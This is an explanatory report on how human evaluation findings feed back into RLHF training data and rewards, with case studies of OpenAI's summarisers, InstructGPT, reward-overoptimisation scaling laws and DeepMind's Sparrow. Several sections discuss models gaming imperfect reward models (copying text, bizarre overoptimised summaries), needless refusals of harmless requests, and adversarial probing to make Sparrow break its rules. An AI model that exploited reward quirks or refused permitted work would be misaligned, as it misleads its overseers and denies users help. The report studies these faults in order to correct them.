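# Using human evaluation findings to shape training data and rewards during model development

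## How human evaluation connects to training

In human evaluation of a language model, people judge the text that the model produces. In a pairwise comparison, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer its answer to another model's. Raters can also score single answers, tick faults on a list or write comments. Developers use these judgments to decide whether a new model is fit to release, and many also use them to change the model. A score is of limited help in changing a model because developers need a finding, which is a specific conclusion about what is wrong and where, such as "the model refuses harmless questions about running a server". One round of this process consists of an evaluation, a change to the training data or the reward, a new training run and another evaluation.

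### From pretraining to a chat model

Developers first train a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. This pretraining gives the model most of its knowledge but doesn't train it to reliably answer questions. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists two further stages in the usual pipeline, supervised fine-tuning and then "alignment", which may or may not use reinforcement learning. The best-known form of alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins partly to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Most accounts of RLHF start from InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI built with about 40 hired labellers and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu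 and colleagues, 2022).

Supervised fine-tuning is further training on example answers that the model should imitate. For InstructGPT, labellers wrote example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers and the labellers themselves. Training then raised the probability of each token in an example answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Developers usually compute the error on the answer alone, so the model learns to write answers rather than prompts. The model also learns any bad habits in the example answers. In *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject, Lambert puts the useful minimum for a specialised domain at only 1,000 to 10,000 good examples.

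Writing answers is slow, and people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to compose one. The next step therefore uses comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine answers to a prompt and asked for a ranking; nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs. On these pairs they trained a reward model, a model that predicts how people would score an answer. The training rests on a statistical model of paired choices that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and for each pair it minimises this quantity:

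loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Here x is the prompt, "chosen" is the answer the rater preferred, "rejected" is the other answer, and r is the single number the reward model gives an answer as its score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the two scores into the probability that a rater would prefer the chosen answer. If the scores are equal, that probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores two points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss drops to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training strongly adjusts the scores in the opposite direction.

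This formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding five to every score changes nothing, so a high reward means that an answer is better than the alternatives, not that it is good. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer in a pair may itself be wrong, only less so than the rejected one. The formula also doesn't record why a rater rejected an answer. Rejecting one for a false claim produces the same kind of data point as rejecting one for rudeness, so the reward model has to learn the difference from many examples, and it may not succeed.

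Raters also disagree with each other. Among InstructGPT's training labellers, inter-rater agreement (the rate at which different raters give the same judgement on the same item) was about 73%. The reward models predicted the preferences of labellers whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, which is about the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other.

In the last step, the model generates answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. No person reads these answers. Any quirk in the reward model is therefore open to exploitation, and training that presses too hard leads to reward overoptimisation, where the score rises while human judgement of the answers falls (OpenAI's summarisation models later became the standard illustration). The usual brake is a penalty for drifting away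 from the starting model. Its measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In words: take the answers that the new model gives, work out for each one how much more probable it is now than under the starting model, and average the logarithms of those ratios. As a formula, with the sum running over all possible answers y to a prompt:

KL(new ‖ start) = Σ new(y) × log( new(y) / start(y) )

The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows quickly when the new model often gives an answer that the starting model almost never gave. Training maximises the average of r(x, y) minus β times this divergence, where the developers choose β.

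The choice of β has large effects. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert shows that the ideal result of this training is to multiply each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and then rescale the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the starting model refuses a harmless question 10% of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores a refusal one point above a helpful answer. If those are the only two possible answers, the ideal model refuses 23% of the time at β = 1 and 94% of the time at β = 0.2. A stronger penalty (a larger β) limits the damage from a mistaken reward but doesn't correct the mistake.

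By 2026 the penalty was no longer universal. Lambert reports that developers of reasoning models often dropped it, and that GLM-5 and Kimi K3 were trained without it. Much of that work relies on verifiable rewards, such as a reward for a maths answer that a program confirms is correct, which are much harder to exploit than a model of human taste. The penalty is still the most common safeguard in RLHF.

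Rejection sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model, and several of the best-known chat models have relied on it. Developers generate several answers to each prompt (10 to 30 or more), keep the one that the reward model scores highest and fine-tune on it as if a labeller had written it. In a worked table of five prompts with four answers each, Lambert compares keeping the best answer to every prompt with keeping the five highest-scoring answers overall. Under the overall rule, one prompt contributes two answers, and another, whose best answer scored only 0.6, contributes none. This rule drops the prompts that the model handles badly, which matters when developers are trying to repair a weakness. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), another alternative, trains on the chosen and rejected answers themselves and needs no separate reward model.

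### Three routes from a finding to a changed model

A human evaluation finding can change a model through the training data, the reward, or the written description of desired behaviour that people use to create both.

Changing the training data is the most direct way to use evaluation findings. Developers can collect new examples, filter out bad ones, relabel examples whose answers were wrong, or reweight the set so that some kinds of example appear more often. In the loop Lambert describes for fine-tuning data, developers find the evaluations where the model lags, build data for those skills, mix it in and evaluate again. Even a written complaint can become training data. In the method of *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a person criticises an answer, a model writes several revisions in response, a scoring function picks the revision that best takes the criticism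 into account, and the developers fine-tune on the chosen revisions. This only works if the model can act on criticism, because a bad revision makes a bad training example. Asked to remove offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and a version with about 350 million parameters 1% of the time, though models have improved a great deal since 2022.

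Changing the reward usually means collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that developers can repeat the comparison and reinforcement steps indefinitely, gathering comparisons on the current best model each time, although most of their own comparisons came from the earlier fine-tuned models. The reward model must score the current model's answers, and comparisons between older answers may contain no examples of a new fault. Developers therefore prefer on-policy data, meaning answers that the current model produced. They can also leave the reward model alone and add a separate signal for one behaviour, or write a rule that deducts points for it. This creates a composite reward, a weighted sum of several signals. It gives finer control, but the RLHF Book (the current text of Lambert's textbook) warns that a more specific reward function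 brings a strong risk of unstable training.

Training data and rewards are both based on a written document, which may be a set of instructions to labellers, a list of character traits or a public policy. The RLHF Book quotes Amanda Askell of Anthropic on how a list of traits becomes training material. The model writes questions that bear on a trait, answers them and then ranks its answers by how well they fit the trait. Changing a sentence in the list therefore changes both the examples and the rankings. InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the final models, so the training and the final test had somewhat different aims. Ouyang and colleagues disclosed this change in priorities and left the difficult design decisions for later work.

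### An invented example: 500 comparisons

Suppose a developer compares a new model with the current one on 500 prompts, and raters prefer the new model's answer 270 times. The win rate is 54%. Its 95% interval is 0.54 ± 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 500), or roughly 49.6% to 58.4%, which includes a tie. At the same win rate, about 600 comparisons would barely exclude a tie. A developer who had only the win rate could do little except collect more comparisons.

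But the raters also tagged the reason for each of the 230 losses, and 60 of the tags were "needless refusal". That is 26% of the losses, with an interval of about 20% to 32%, so the fault is common even at the low end. If a repair turned all 60 into wins and changed no other results, the win rate would be 66%; if it turned half of them, 60%. These figures are optimistic, because an answer that no longer refuses can still lose. The tags also cover only losses, and some of the 270 wins may have come from needless refusals by the old model.

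An evaluation form has a tag for needless refusals only if its designer thought of it in advance. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers eleven yes-or-no questions about each answer, covering problems such as invented facts, violent content and harmful advice, but none asked about needless refusals. Labellers would probably have marked those as "fails to follow the correct instruction", along with quite different failures.

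The data route begins with someone reading the 60 prompts. Many might contain a word that sounds violent. The RLHF Book describes a chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process on the grounds that harming processes or living beings is unethical. The team would search its fine-tuning data for refusals of similar prompts, delete them or replace them with helpful answers, and add new examples that use the same vocabulary harmlessly. It would keep the examples that rightly refuse dangerous requests, and perhaps give them more weight, since otherwise the easiest behaviour for the model to learn is never to refuse. Rejection sampling could supply the new answers, but if the reward model favours refusals, it will select refusals.

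So the team should also run the reward model on the 60 losing pairs. If it scores the refusals above the helpful answers, the reward is at fault. The team could then collect on-policy comparisons between refusals and helpful answers, including prompts where refusing is right, and retrain the reward model. Or it could add a detector that subtracts points for needless refusals, though this might also penalise justified refusals that look similar. If the reward model already prefers the helpful answers, collecting more comparisons would probably waste money, and the team should check the KL penalty instead. Suppose a starting model refuses a question 90% of the time and is trained with a KL penalty of β = 1 on a reward that correctly favours helping by one point. Even if training reached its optimum, the model would still refuse the question 77% of the time. In that case it is better to fix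 the fine-tuning data, which taught the starting model to refuse so often.

Both diagnoses assume that the raters and the labellers were working to the same standard. Suppose instead that the labellers were instructed to "refuse requests that mention killing". The refusals in the training data would then be correct under the instructions, and deleting them would help only until the labellers produced the next batch. The team would have to rewrite the instruction, for instance to ask what the user is likely to do with the answer, and then relabel the affected examples and comparisons. This repair takes the most work and has the widest side effects, because every later judgement will follow the new instruction.

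The RLHF Book calls changing the training data the accepted remedy for excessive refusals, and it is a sensible default. But scoring 60 pairs and rereading a page of instructions takes little time, and either check could show that changing the data would leave the underlying cause in place.

### Why the same judgements cannot then serve as the test

Once the team has acted on those 500 comparisons, it cannot rerun them and report the new win rate as independent evidence. The most obvious reason is that the model may have trained on the prompts, in which case success on them shows little about other prompts. Models also train on evaluation prompts by accident. The RLHF Book describes how the developers of Tülu 3, an open model, searched popular training sets for word sequences shared with evaluation prompts and found overlaps with several well-known tests.

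A test becomes less reliable when a team uses it to choose between models, even if its prompts stay out of the training data. Suppose a team retrains a model ten times, no version is better than the old model, and each is compared with it 500 times. By chance alone, the best of the ten would have a win rate of about 53.4% on average, close to the 54% at the start of this example. If the team picks that version and reports its score, the score partly reflects luck, and the problem grows with each further version it tries. Public leaderboards can lead to the same kind of selection on a larger scale, as developers' use of Chatbot Arena later showed.

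Preferences that raters share are harder to remove. If the raters like long, confident answers, the reward model learns to score them highly, the trained model produces them, and the same raters approve. Developers therefore try to keep a held-out evaluation, whose prompts and results they do not use in training or development decisions. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose prompts were not in the training data, and also hired labellers who had produced none of that data. The new labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labellers did. This is decent evidence that the model had not merely learned the habits of one small team, but the new labellers came from the same vendors, so it cannot rule out a bias common to that whole workforce.

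In the invented case, the old 500 prompts remain useful for checking during development whether a fix has worked. The final test needs 500 new prompts of the same kind, preferably with some new raters, and a separate set of dangerous requests to check that the model still refuses them. On the new prompts, a drop in losses to needless refusal will be easier to detect than a change in the overall win rate. These losses made up 12% of all comparisons the first time, with an interval of about 9% to 15%. If they fell to 4%, the new interval would be about 2% to 6%, entirely below the old one, even if the overall win rate were still not clearly different from a tie.

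## OpenAI's summarisation models, 2019 to 2022

In one of the first attempts to train a language model on human comparisons, OpenAI's raters and researchers had different ideas of a good answer. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. Two tasks were to continue a book passage in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and 5,000 comparisons were enough for good results on both. The other two were to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and posts on Reddit, where users often end a long post with a summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The researchers collected up to 60,000 labels for these, but the models learned mainly to copy from the source text.

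### Why the raters rewarded copying

The model trained on the most human labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Ziegler and colleagues described such models as "smart copiers" because they skipped greetings and other preamble. On Reddit posts, raters preferred the model to one with ordinary supervised fine-tuning 97% of the time, and to the posters' own summaries 96% of the time. But a trivial program that returned the first three sentences of the post also beat the posters' summaries 97% of the time, and it beat the trained model by 55% to 45%. Few people would call the opening of a post a better summary than one its author wrote, so the scores were hard to trust.

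The instructions to raters partly explain why the model learned to copy. They described a good summary as one that is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, and a bad one as including information that isn't in the text. They didn't mention copying. Before any training on comparisons, GPT-2 copied some of the time, and its copied summaries were accurate while most of its others weren't. Raters reasonably preferred the accurate ones, so the reward model learned to score copying highly, and reinforcement learning made copying the norm. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 of the copying model's were accurate, compared with 8 from the supervised model, which paraphrased badly and often swapped people's names.

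It is less clear why raters also preferred copies to summaries by the people who wrote the posts. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that raters saved time by mostly checking for copying, since it is much quicker to see whether a sentence appears in the source than to read and understand both texts well enough to judge a paraphrase. The agreement rates are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. Raters and researchers each chose the best of four summaries, so random answers would agree 25% of the time. Two researchers agreed 61% of the time and two raters 46%, but a researcher and a rater agreed only 38% of the time. Raters who shared a shortcut would likewise agree more with each other than with the researchers. However, the 38% figure has a margin of five points either way, so the gap could be smaller than it looks.

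The checks on raters did not catch the problem. Scale AI, the labelling company, mixed in test questions that a few trusted raters had already answered, and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. These questions used summaries from the original model, so they resembled the real work less and less as training changed the model. Labels also entered training continuously, and the system retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, so some of a poor rater's labels could already have shaped the reward by the time Scale spotted that person. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not obviously have fixed the problem either. On Reddit posts, the 60,000-label model beat the 30,000-label model only 40% of the time, though results varied a good deal between training runs.

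In one of the same project's style tasks, a coding error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model still wrote fluent English, but training now pushed it towards the lowest ratings. Because the instructions told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon produced only that kind of text. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to halt a bad run, like the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota assembly line stop production.

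### Rebuilding the labelling

Much of the same team tried again a year later with GPT-3-style models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) attributed the earlier failure to a mismatch between what the researchers wanted and what the labellers rewarded, and they changed how they hired, taught and supervised labellers.

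The researchers first did the comparisons themselves. They then hired a few labellers and discussed disagreements with them before writing instructions for a larger group, recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies. New labellers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they were told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Labellers earned an hourly wage, so they had no incentive to rush, as they would have if paid per item.

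The new instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, concision and matching its style. The list still didn't mention copying, but accuracy now came third, so a sentence copied from the top of a post could no longer win on accuracy alone. Labellers also had to write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post. The researchers added this step because people who already know the story tend to overlook ambiguous sentences. It probably also discouraged the old shortcut of matching a summary's wording to the source, since labellers had to work out the summary's meaning first.

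Labellers then marked their preference on a nine-point scale that recorded how sure they were. Between 10% and 20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare labellers and show them where they disagreed. The researchers occasionally answered questions themselves, ran a chat room and office hours, and dismissed the weakest performers. Most batches also compared the supervised model's summaries with the posters' own. A drift in the preference rate between the two would have suggested that the labellers' standards were changing, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

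The team no longer fed labels into training as they arrived. It sent out a large batch, waited for the labels, trained a new reward model on everything collected so far, then trained new summarisers against that model and sampled from them for later batches. The four generations of reward model were trained on roughly 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000 comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for which models to sample and chose what seemed best at the time. Collecting labels this way was slower, but it gave them time to check the labels before using them.

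### Whether the new labels were better

Labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time on a subset of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, because choosing between two summaries gives 50% agreement by chance. A rough correction is to measure how far each figure lies between chance and perfect agreement.

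| Pair | 2019, raw (chance 25%) | 2019, corrected | 2020, raw (chance 50%) | 2020, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% | 48% | 73% | 46% |
| Labeller and researcher | 38% | 17% | 77% | 54% |
| Two labellers | 46% | 28% | 72% | 44% |

The labellers' agreement with the researchers tripled, while the researchers' agreement with each other hardly changed, which suggests that the task was about as ambiguous as before. The 77% figure comes from summaries by a single supervised model. Across all the training data, labellers and researchers agreed about 73% of the time, or 46% after correction, which is still far above the 2019 figure. Much of the remaining disagreement was apparently a matter of judgement that discussion could settle, since researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time after discussing a comparison.

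The team tried to clean the data by removing low-confidence labels, but this made the reward model less accurate. Excluding workers with lower agreement rates did not help either. Taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually preferred to collect single labels for three different comparisons.

The resulting models were clearly better than their predecessors by the labellers' standard. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The figure for the 6.7-billion-parameter model was about 70%. Its summaries were longer than the posters', and when Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, the figure fell to about 65%. Length also accounted for about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same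 size. In a separate rating on four qualities, its largest advantage was in covering the important points.

The copying largely went away as well. Stiennon and colleagues measured the overlap in pairs of consecutive words between a Reddit summary and its post. It was 46% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, slightly below the supervised model's 49%, and 53% for the smaller model, slightly above. The new labels explain only part of the improvement, because the 2020 models started from supervised fine-tuning on human summaries, while the 2019 models that copied heavily started from plain GPT-2. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model that started from supervised fine-tuning, and it copied whole sentences on Reddit only 6% of the time, even with the old labels.

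Labellers' judgements of summaries that involved no training are a better test of whether the judging changed. In 2019 labellers overwhelmingly preferred the opening sentences of a Reddit post to the poster's own summary, but in 2020 such extracts did badly. The judging had changed in some way, although the researchers had also removed many short, poor summaries from the dataset, so the extracts were being compared with better summaries.

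On news articles, labellers still preferred the first three sentences to the official summary, rating them 6.2 out of 7 on average against 5.5. This time the researchers sampled 143 judgements and looked closely at 20 in which the first three sentences won by three points or more. In 13 of the 20, the official summary left out a key point, often because its writer had assumed that readers would see the headline. In 10, it added information that wasn't in the article. The researchers concluded that the labellers' preference was reasonable. This casts some doubt on the 2019 diagnosis, since at least on news articles, raters may have liked copies as much because the official summaries were poor as because they checked carelessly.

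### Training until people disagreed

Even with better labels, the reward model only approximated labellers' judgements. To test how far they could trust it, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers against their third-generation reward model, weakening the KL penalty each time so that the summariser moved further from the supervised model. Labellers then compared the results with the posters' summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With further training, the reward model predicted continued improvement while human preference fell, and eventually labellers preferred the summaries it scored lower.

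At a KL divergence of 250, the model wrote summaries in much the same bizarre style whatever the post. A typical summary described someone "stubbornly" doing something, followed by three question marks, a complaint about negative effects of some kind and a misspelt plea for help. Readers could still tell what the post was about. The team's final models had KL divergences of 14 and 18.

Smaller faults in the reward models show where such habits may come from. People judged corrections that shortened a summary to be improvements about 76% of the time, but the larger final reward model scored the shorter version higher less than two-thirds of the time. The smaller model also tended to score summaries higher for ending with a needless "What should I do?", even on a forum where people share embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. This is probably because more than half of the training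 posts came from a single relationships forum. The larger model usually scored such summaries lower.

In the last batch, the team collected about 17,600 new comparisons. Nearly half compared summaries from the same strongly trained model, at a divergence of about 9 or 19. This on-policy data covered the kind of text on which the previous reward model was least reliable. Overoptimisation later also appeared in a live product, in the twelfth version of Meta's social chat model.

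### The shape of the peak

Tracing the whole curve with human judgements would have been expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model as the judge instead. This "gold" judge was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

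They used reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which is rejection sampling without the fine-tuning: it simply returns whichever of n answers the proxy scores highest. To measure how far the output had moved, they took d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n they calculated the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. Setting the starting model's average gold score to zero, they found that these formulas fitted the results:

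best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the average gold score. A larger α means more benefit from optimisation, and a larger β means that the benefit runs out sooner. Both constants depend on the method and the reward model. In each case, R peaks where the slope is zero.

For best-of-n, R = αd − βd², so the slope is α − 2βd and the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). A chart caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The peak is therefore at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the score there is β times that distance.

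If best-of-n had α = 0.8 and β = 0.16 (made-up values, since the fitted ones appear only in charts), the gold score would peak at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. The maximum score would be 1.0, or one standard deviation of the gold scores. Choosing from 10 answers would achieve 72% of that, and choosing from 30 would achieve 86%. If real values were anything like these, developers who use rejection sampling with 10 to 30 answers would stay well short of the peak in each round.

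If α = 0.45 and β = 0.15 for reinforcement learning, the score peaks at 1.11 when d = e², or about 7.4, which is a divergence of about 55. By d = 20 the whole gain has gone. If a better reward model lowers β by a fifth, to 0.12, the peak moves to d = 15.6 and the score there rises to 1.88. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a smaller β under reinforcement learning while α stayed about the same, so modest improvements in a reward model can allow much more optimisation before the score starts to fall.

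The formula for best-of-n passed a fairly demanding test by predicting the results for up to 60,000 answers per prompt, although it was chosen after seeing results for only up to 1,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less secure because it can't be right at the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Gao and colleagues attributed the fall after the peak mostly to answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the model's score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimisation partly selects answers whose scores are too high by chance, but the true score keeps rising. With a noise variance half that of the true scores, the true score rises two points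 for every three points of apparent gain. Gao and colleagues connected the noise with α and the failure on unfamiliar answers with β.

Three of their results can help a team decide where to spend its effort. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't improve the gold score, but training once on four times as many improved it substantially. A KL penalty acted like early stopping, halting the model sooner without improving the gold score at a given KL distance. They warned that the KL penalty result might depend on their training settings.

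The formula also suggests why repeated rounds help. Suppose that a team covers the distance d in k equal steps, collects fresh comparisons after each and trains a new reward model with the same α and β. Adding up the gains from the k steps gives

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The improvement over a single long run is βd log k. In the example above, covering a distance of 7.4 in four steps rather than one would raise the score from 1.11 to about 2.64. That gain is surely too large. Gao and colleagues expected the rule to break down when the steps became very short, and they hadn't tested it on repeated rounds. Still, the rule predicts that fresh comparisons will reduce the damage from unfamiliar answers but not the part of the loss that comes from noise.

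### What a synthetic judge leaves out

The gold judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair, whereas human labellers disagree on more than a quarter of pairs. It also has the same architecture as the proxies, so it may share some of their blind spots and overrate the same answers. Both differences affect the numbers, but a more serious limitation is that the experiment defines the judge's score as the truth, so it can't detect a fault in the labels themselves. If the judge had scored copied sentences as highly as the raters of 2019 did, copying would have appeared as progress on every curve. Gao and colleagues named this as their main limitation, and later experiments in which raters accepted persuasive wrong answers showed that it matters in practice.

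Later work has supported the general shape more than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, using GPT-4 as the judge. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-n, so these results don't distinguish between them. According to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the divergence of best-of-n sampling, and not always its exact value. The true distance may therefore be somewhat shorter than the one on the charts' horizontal axis, though a peak at a given n stays at that n.

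The most substantial revision concerns the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They report that this rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in tests with a 70-billion-parameter judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule supports the early square-root rise found in the 2022 study. It also implies that returns from more data diminish steeply. If divergence isn't the limit, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons increases the achievable gain by only about 12%.

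That number is discouraging, but its derivation assumes that the team chooses which pairs to compare without knowing anything about the quality of the answers. A team that acts on findings uses what it knows about quality to choose, as Stiennon and colleagues did to some extent when they filled their last batch with summaries from strongly trained models. The ceiling may not apply to comparisons chosen this way. The judge in this study was again a model, so it is no better able than the earlier one to find a fault in human labels.

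### InstructGPT's two sets of priorities

OpenAI extended the method from summaries to general requests with InstructGPT, and there was again a mismatch between two ideas of quality. This time both came from the developers, whose instructions prioritised helpfulness for the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness for the final evaluation.

The model evidently still performed well after the change. Ouyang and colleagues report that labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. For many requests, the most helpful answer is also true and harmless, so the order of priorities makes no difference.

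A difference in priorities between labellers and final raters matters when helpfulness and truthfulness conflict. Suppose a user asks for five quotations in praise of a little-known book, and the model knows of none. A labeller who puts helpfulness first may prefer five plausible inventions to an admission that it knows of none. The reward model learns to score the inventions higher, and reinforcement learning makes them more common. A final rater who puts truthfulness first then marks them as failures. The team sees a rising reward and a falling human score, as in overoptimisation, but here the reward model has correctly learned the labellers' preferences. Stopping training earlier would hide some of the damage, and collecting more comparisons under the old instructions would strengthen the wrong preference in the reward model.

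Gao and colleagues could not have observed this effect, because in their experiment the same reward model labelled the training data and graded the results. That model was trained on InstructGPT's training labels, which put helpfulness first, so a high gold score in their charts means an answer was good by that standard. The raters in InstructGPT's final evaluation might well have disagreed.

A developer can tell the two problems apart by giving a few hundred of the original training comparisons to labellers with the final instructions and counting how often the preferred answer changes. Some changes are inevitable, since InstructGPT's labellers disagreed about 27% of the time even under the same instructions. If the preferred answer changes much more often than that, or if the changes cluster in requests where a helpful answer would be false or harmful, the team needs to rewrite the instructions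 and relabel those comparisons before training another reward model.

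## DeepMind's Sparrow and rewards built from separate rules

InstructGPT's comparisons recorded which answer a labeller preferred, but not whether helpfulness, truth or harm had decided the choice. In 2022 the AI laboratory DeepMind tried asking raters about some of these considerations separately for Sparrow, a dialogue model that answered questions with the help of Google searches. Raters still gave an overall preference between answers, but they also judged whether an answer broke a particular rule written in plain English.

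Google DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) gives several of the rules, including "don't make threatening statements" and "don't make hateful or insulting comments". Another rule barred the model from pretending to have a human identity, and others dealt with possibly harmful advice. The team based the rules on existing research into harmful language and on expert advice, and called them preliminary. Each rule is narrow enough that a rater can judge whether a response breaks it without first deciding what makes a good answer overall.

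### How a round of Sparrow's training worked

The round started with ordinary comparisons, in which participants saw several answers to the same question and chose the one they liked most. Only some answers came with evidence from the web, so the reward model trained on these choices also learned when an answer should have evidence.

In a separate task, called adversarial probing, participants tried to trick the model into breaking one named rule. This produces examples faster than ordinary use would. A participant trying to make the model claim to be human, for example, will ask about its childhood or its weekend and keep trying after the first failure. Each conversation was then labeled for whether the model broke the rule.

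The team used these labels to train a second reward model, a rule-violation classifier. It takes the text of a rule and a conversation as input and estimates the probability that Sparrow's reply breaks the rule. A single classifier can therefore cover the whole list of rules, and what it learns from examples of insults may help it recognise threats.

Reinforcement learning then used both reward models. A weighted sum is the simplest way to combine two such signals:

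reward = preference score − λ × (sum of the violation probabilities over all rules)

The developers choose λ, which sets how much a violation costs. Suppose a user asks the model whether it would like to go to space. One answer says that it has dreamed of this since childhood. Raters would find it charming, so the preference model gives it 1.5, but the classifier puts the probability of a false claim to be human at 0.9. Another answer says that it is a computer program and can't go anywhere, and gets a preference score of 1.0 and a violation probability of 0.02. If neither answer risks breaking any other rule and λ is 2, the charming answer scores 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3 and the honest one 1.0 − 0.04 = 0.96. With λ at 0.5, the scores are 1.05 and 0.99, and training would favour the false answer even though the classifier had caught it. (All these numbers are invented.)

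After training, participants compared and probed the new model, and their judgements went into the dataset for further training.

### What the separate rules achieved

When participants tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time. The original dialogue model broke rules roughly three times as often. The test used the same kind of probing that produced the training data, so it is good evidence that Sparrow learned to resist these participants, but weaker evidence that it would resist attackers who use other methods or persist longer. Participants also preferred Sparrow's answers to those of the baseline models more often than not, so the rules had not simply made it evasive.

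Truthfulness needed a different approach because even experts find it hard to verify an answer. The team asked participants whether an answer was plausible and whether the evidence shown with it supported it. For factual questions, Sparrow gave a plausible answer with supporting evidence 78% of the time. An answer can pass this test and still be false if the web page used as evidence is wrong or quotes something out of context. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Sparrow still sometimes invented facts.

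The main advantage of targeted judgements is that the team can identify each kind of fault and collect data on it separately. If participants got a model to pretend to be human in 30% of attempts and to insult the user in 2%, the team would know to have them focus on the first fault next, and could check afterwards whether its rate had fallen.

Every rule needs labels, and people annotated more than 14,000 conversations to train Sparrow. Spread evenly over 20 rules, that would be about 700 conversations per rule, and a rule added later would start with none. Geoffrey Irving, one of the DeepMind researchers, told VentureBeat (*Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*) that the long-term goal was many more rules, probably in a hierarchy with general rules at the top and a lot of detail about particular cases below. Labelling conversations by hand for that many rules would be very expensive.

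Faults that nobody has listed are a more serious problem. The Sparrow team found that the model could follow its rules and still show social biases in the distribution of its answers. A model that makes every nurse in its stories a woman and every engineer a man may never write a sentence that a rater would call hateful or insulting. The bias appears only across hundreds of answers, and the raters judged one conversation at a time, so more probing of the existing rules would not have revealed it.

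DeepMind described Sparrow as a proof of concept and didn't release it as a product. OpenAI adopted the idea of separate rules for its own chat models and replaced most of the raters with a language model.

### A model that refused every safe request

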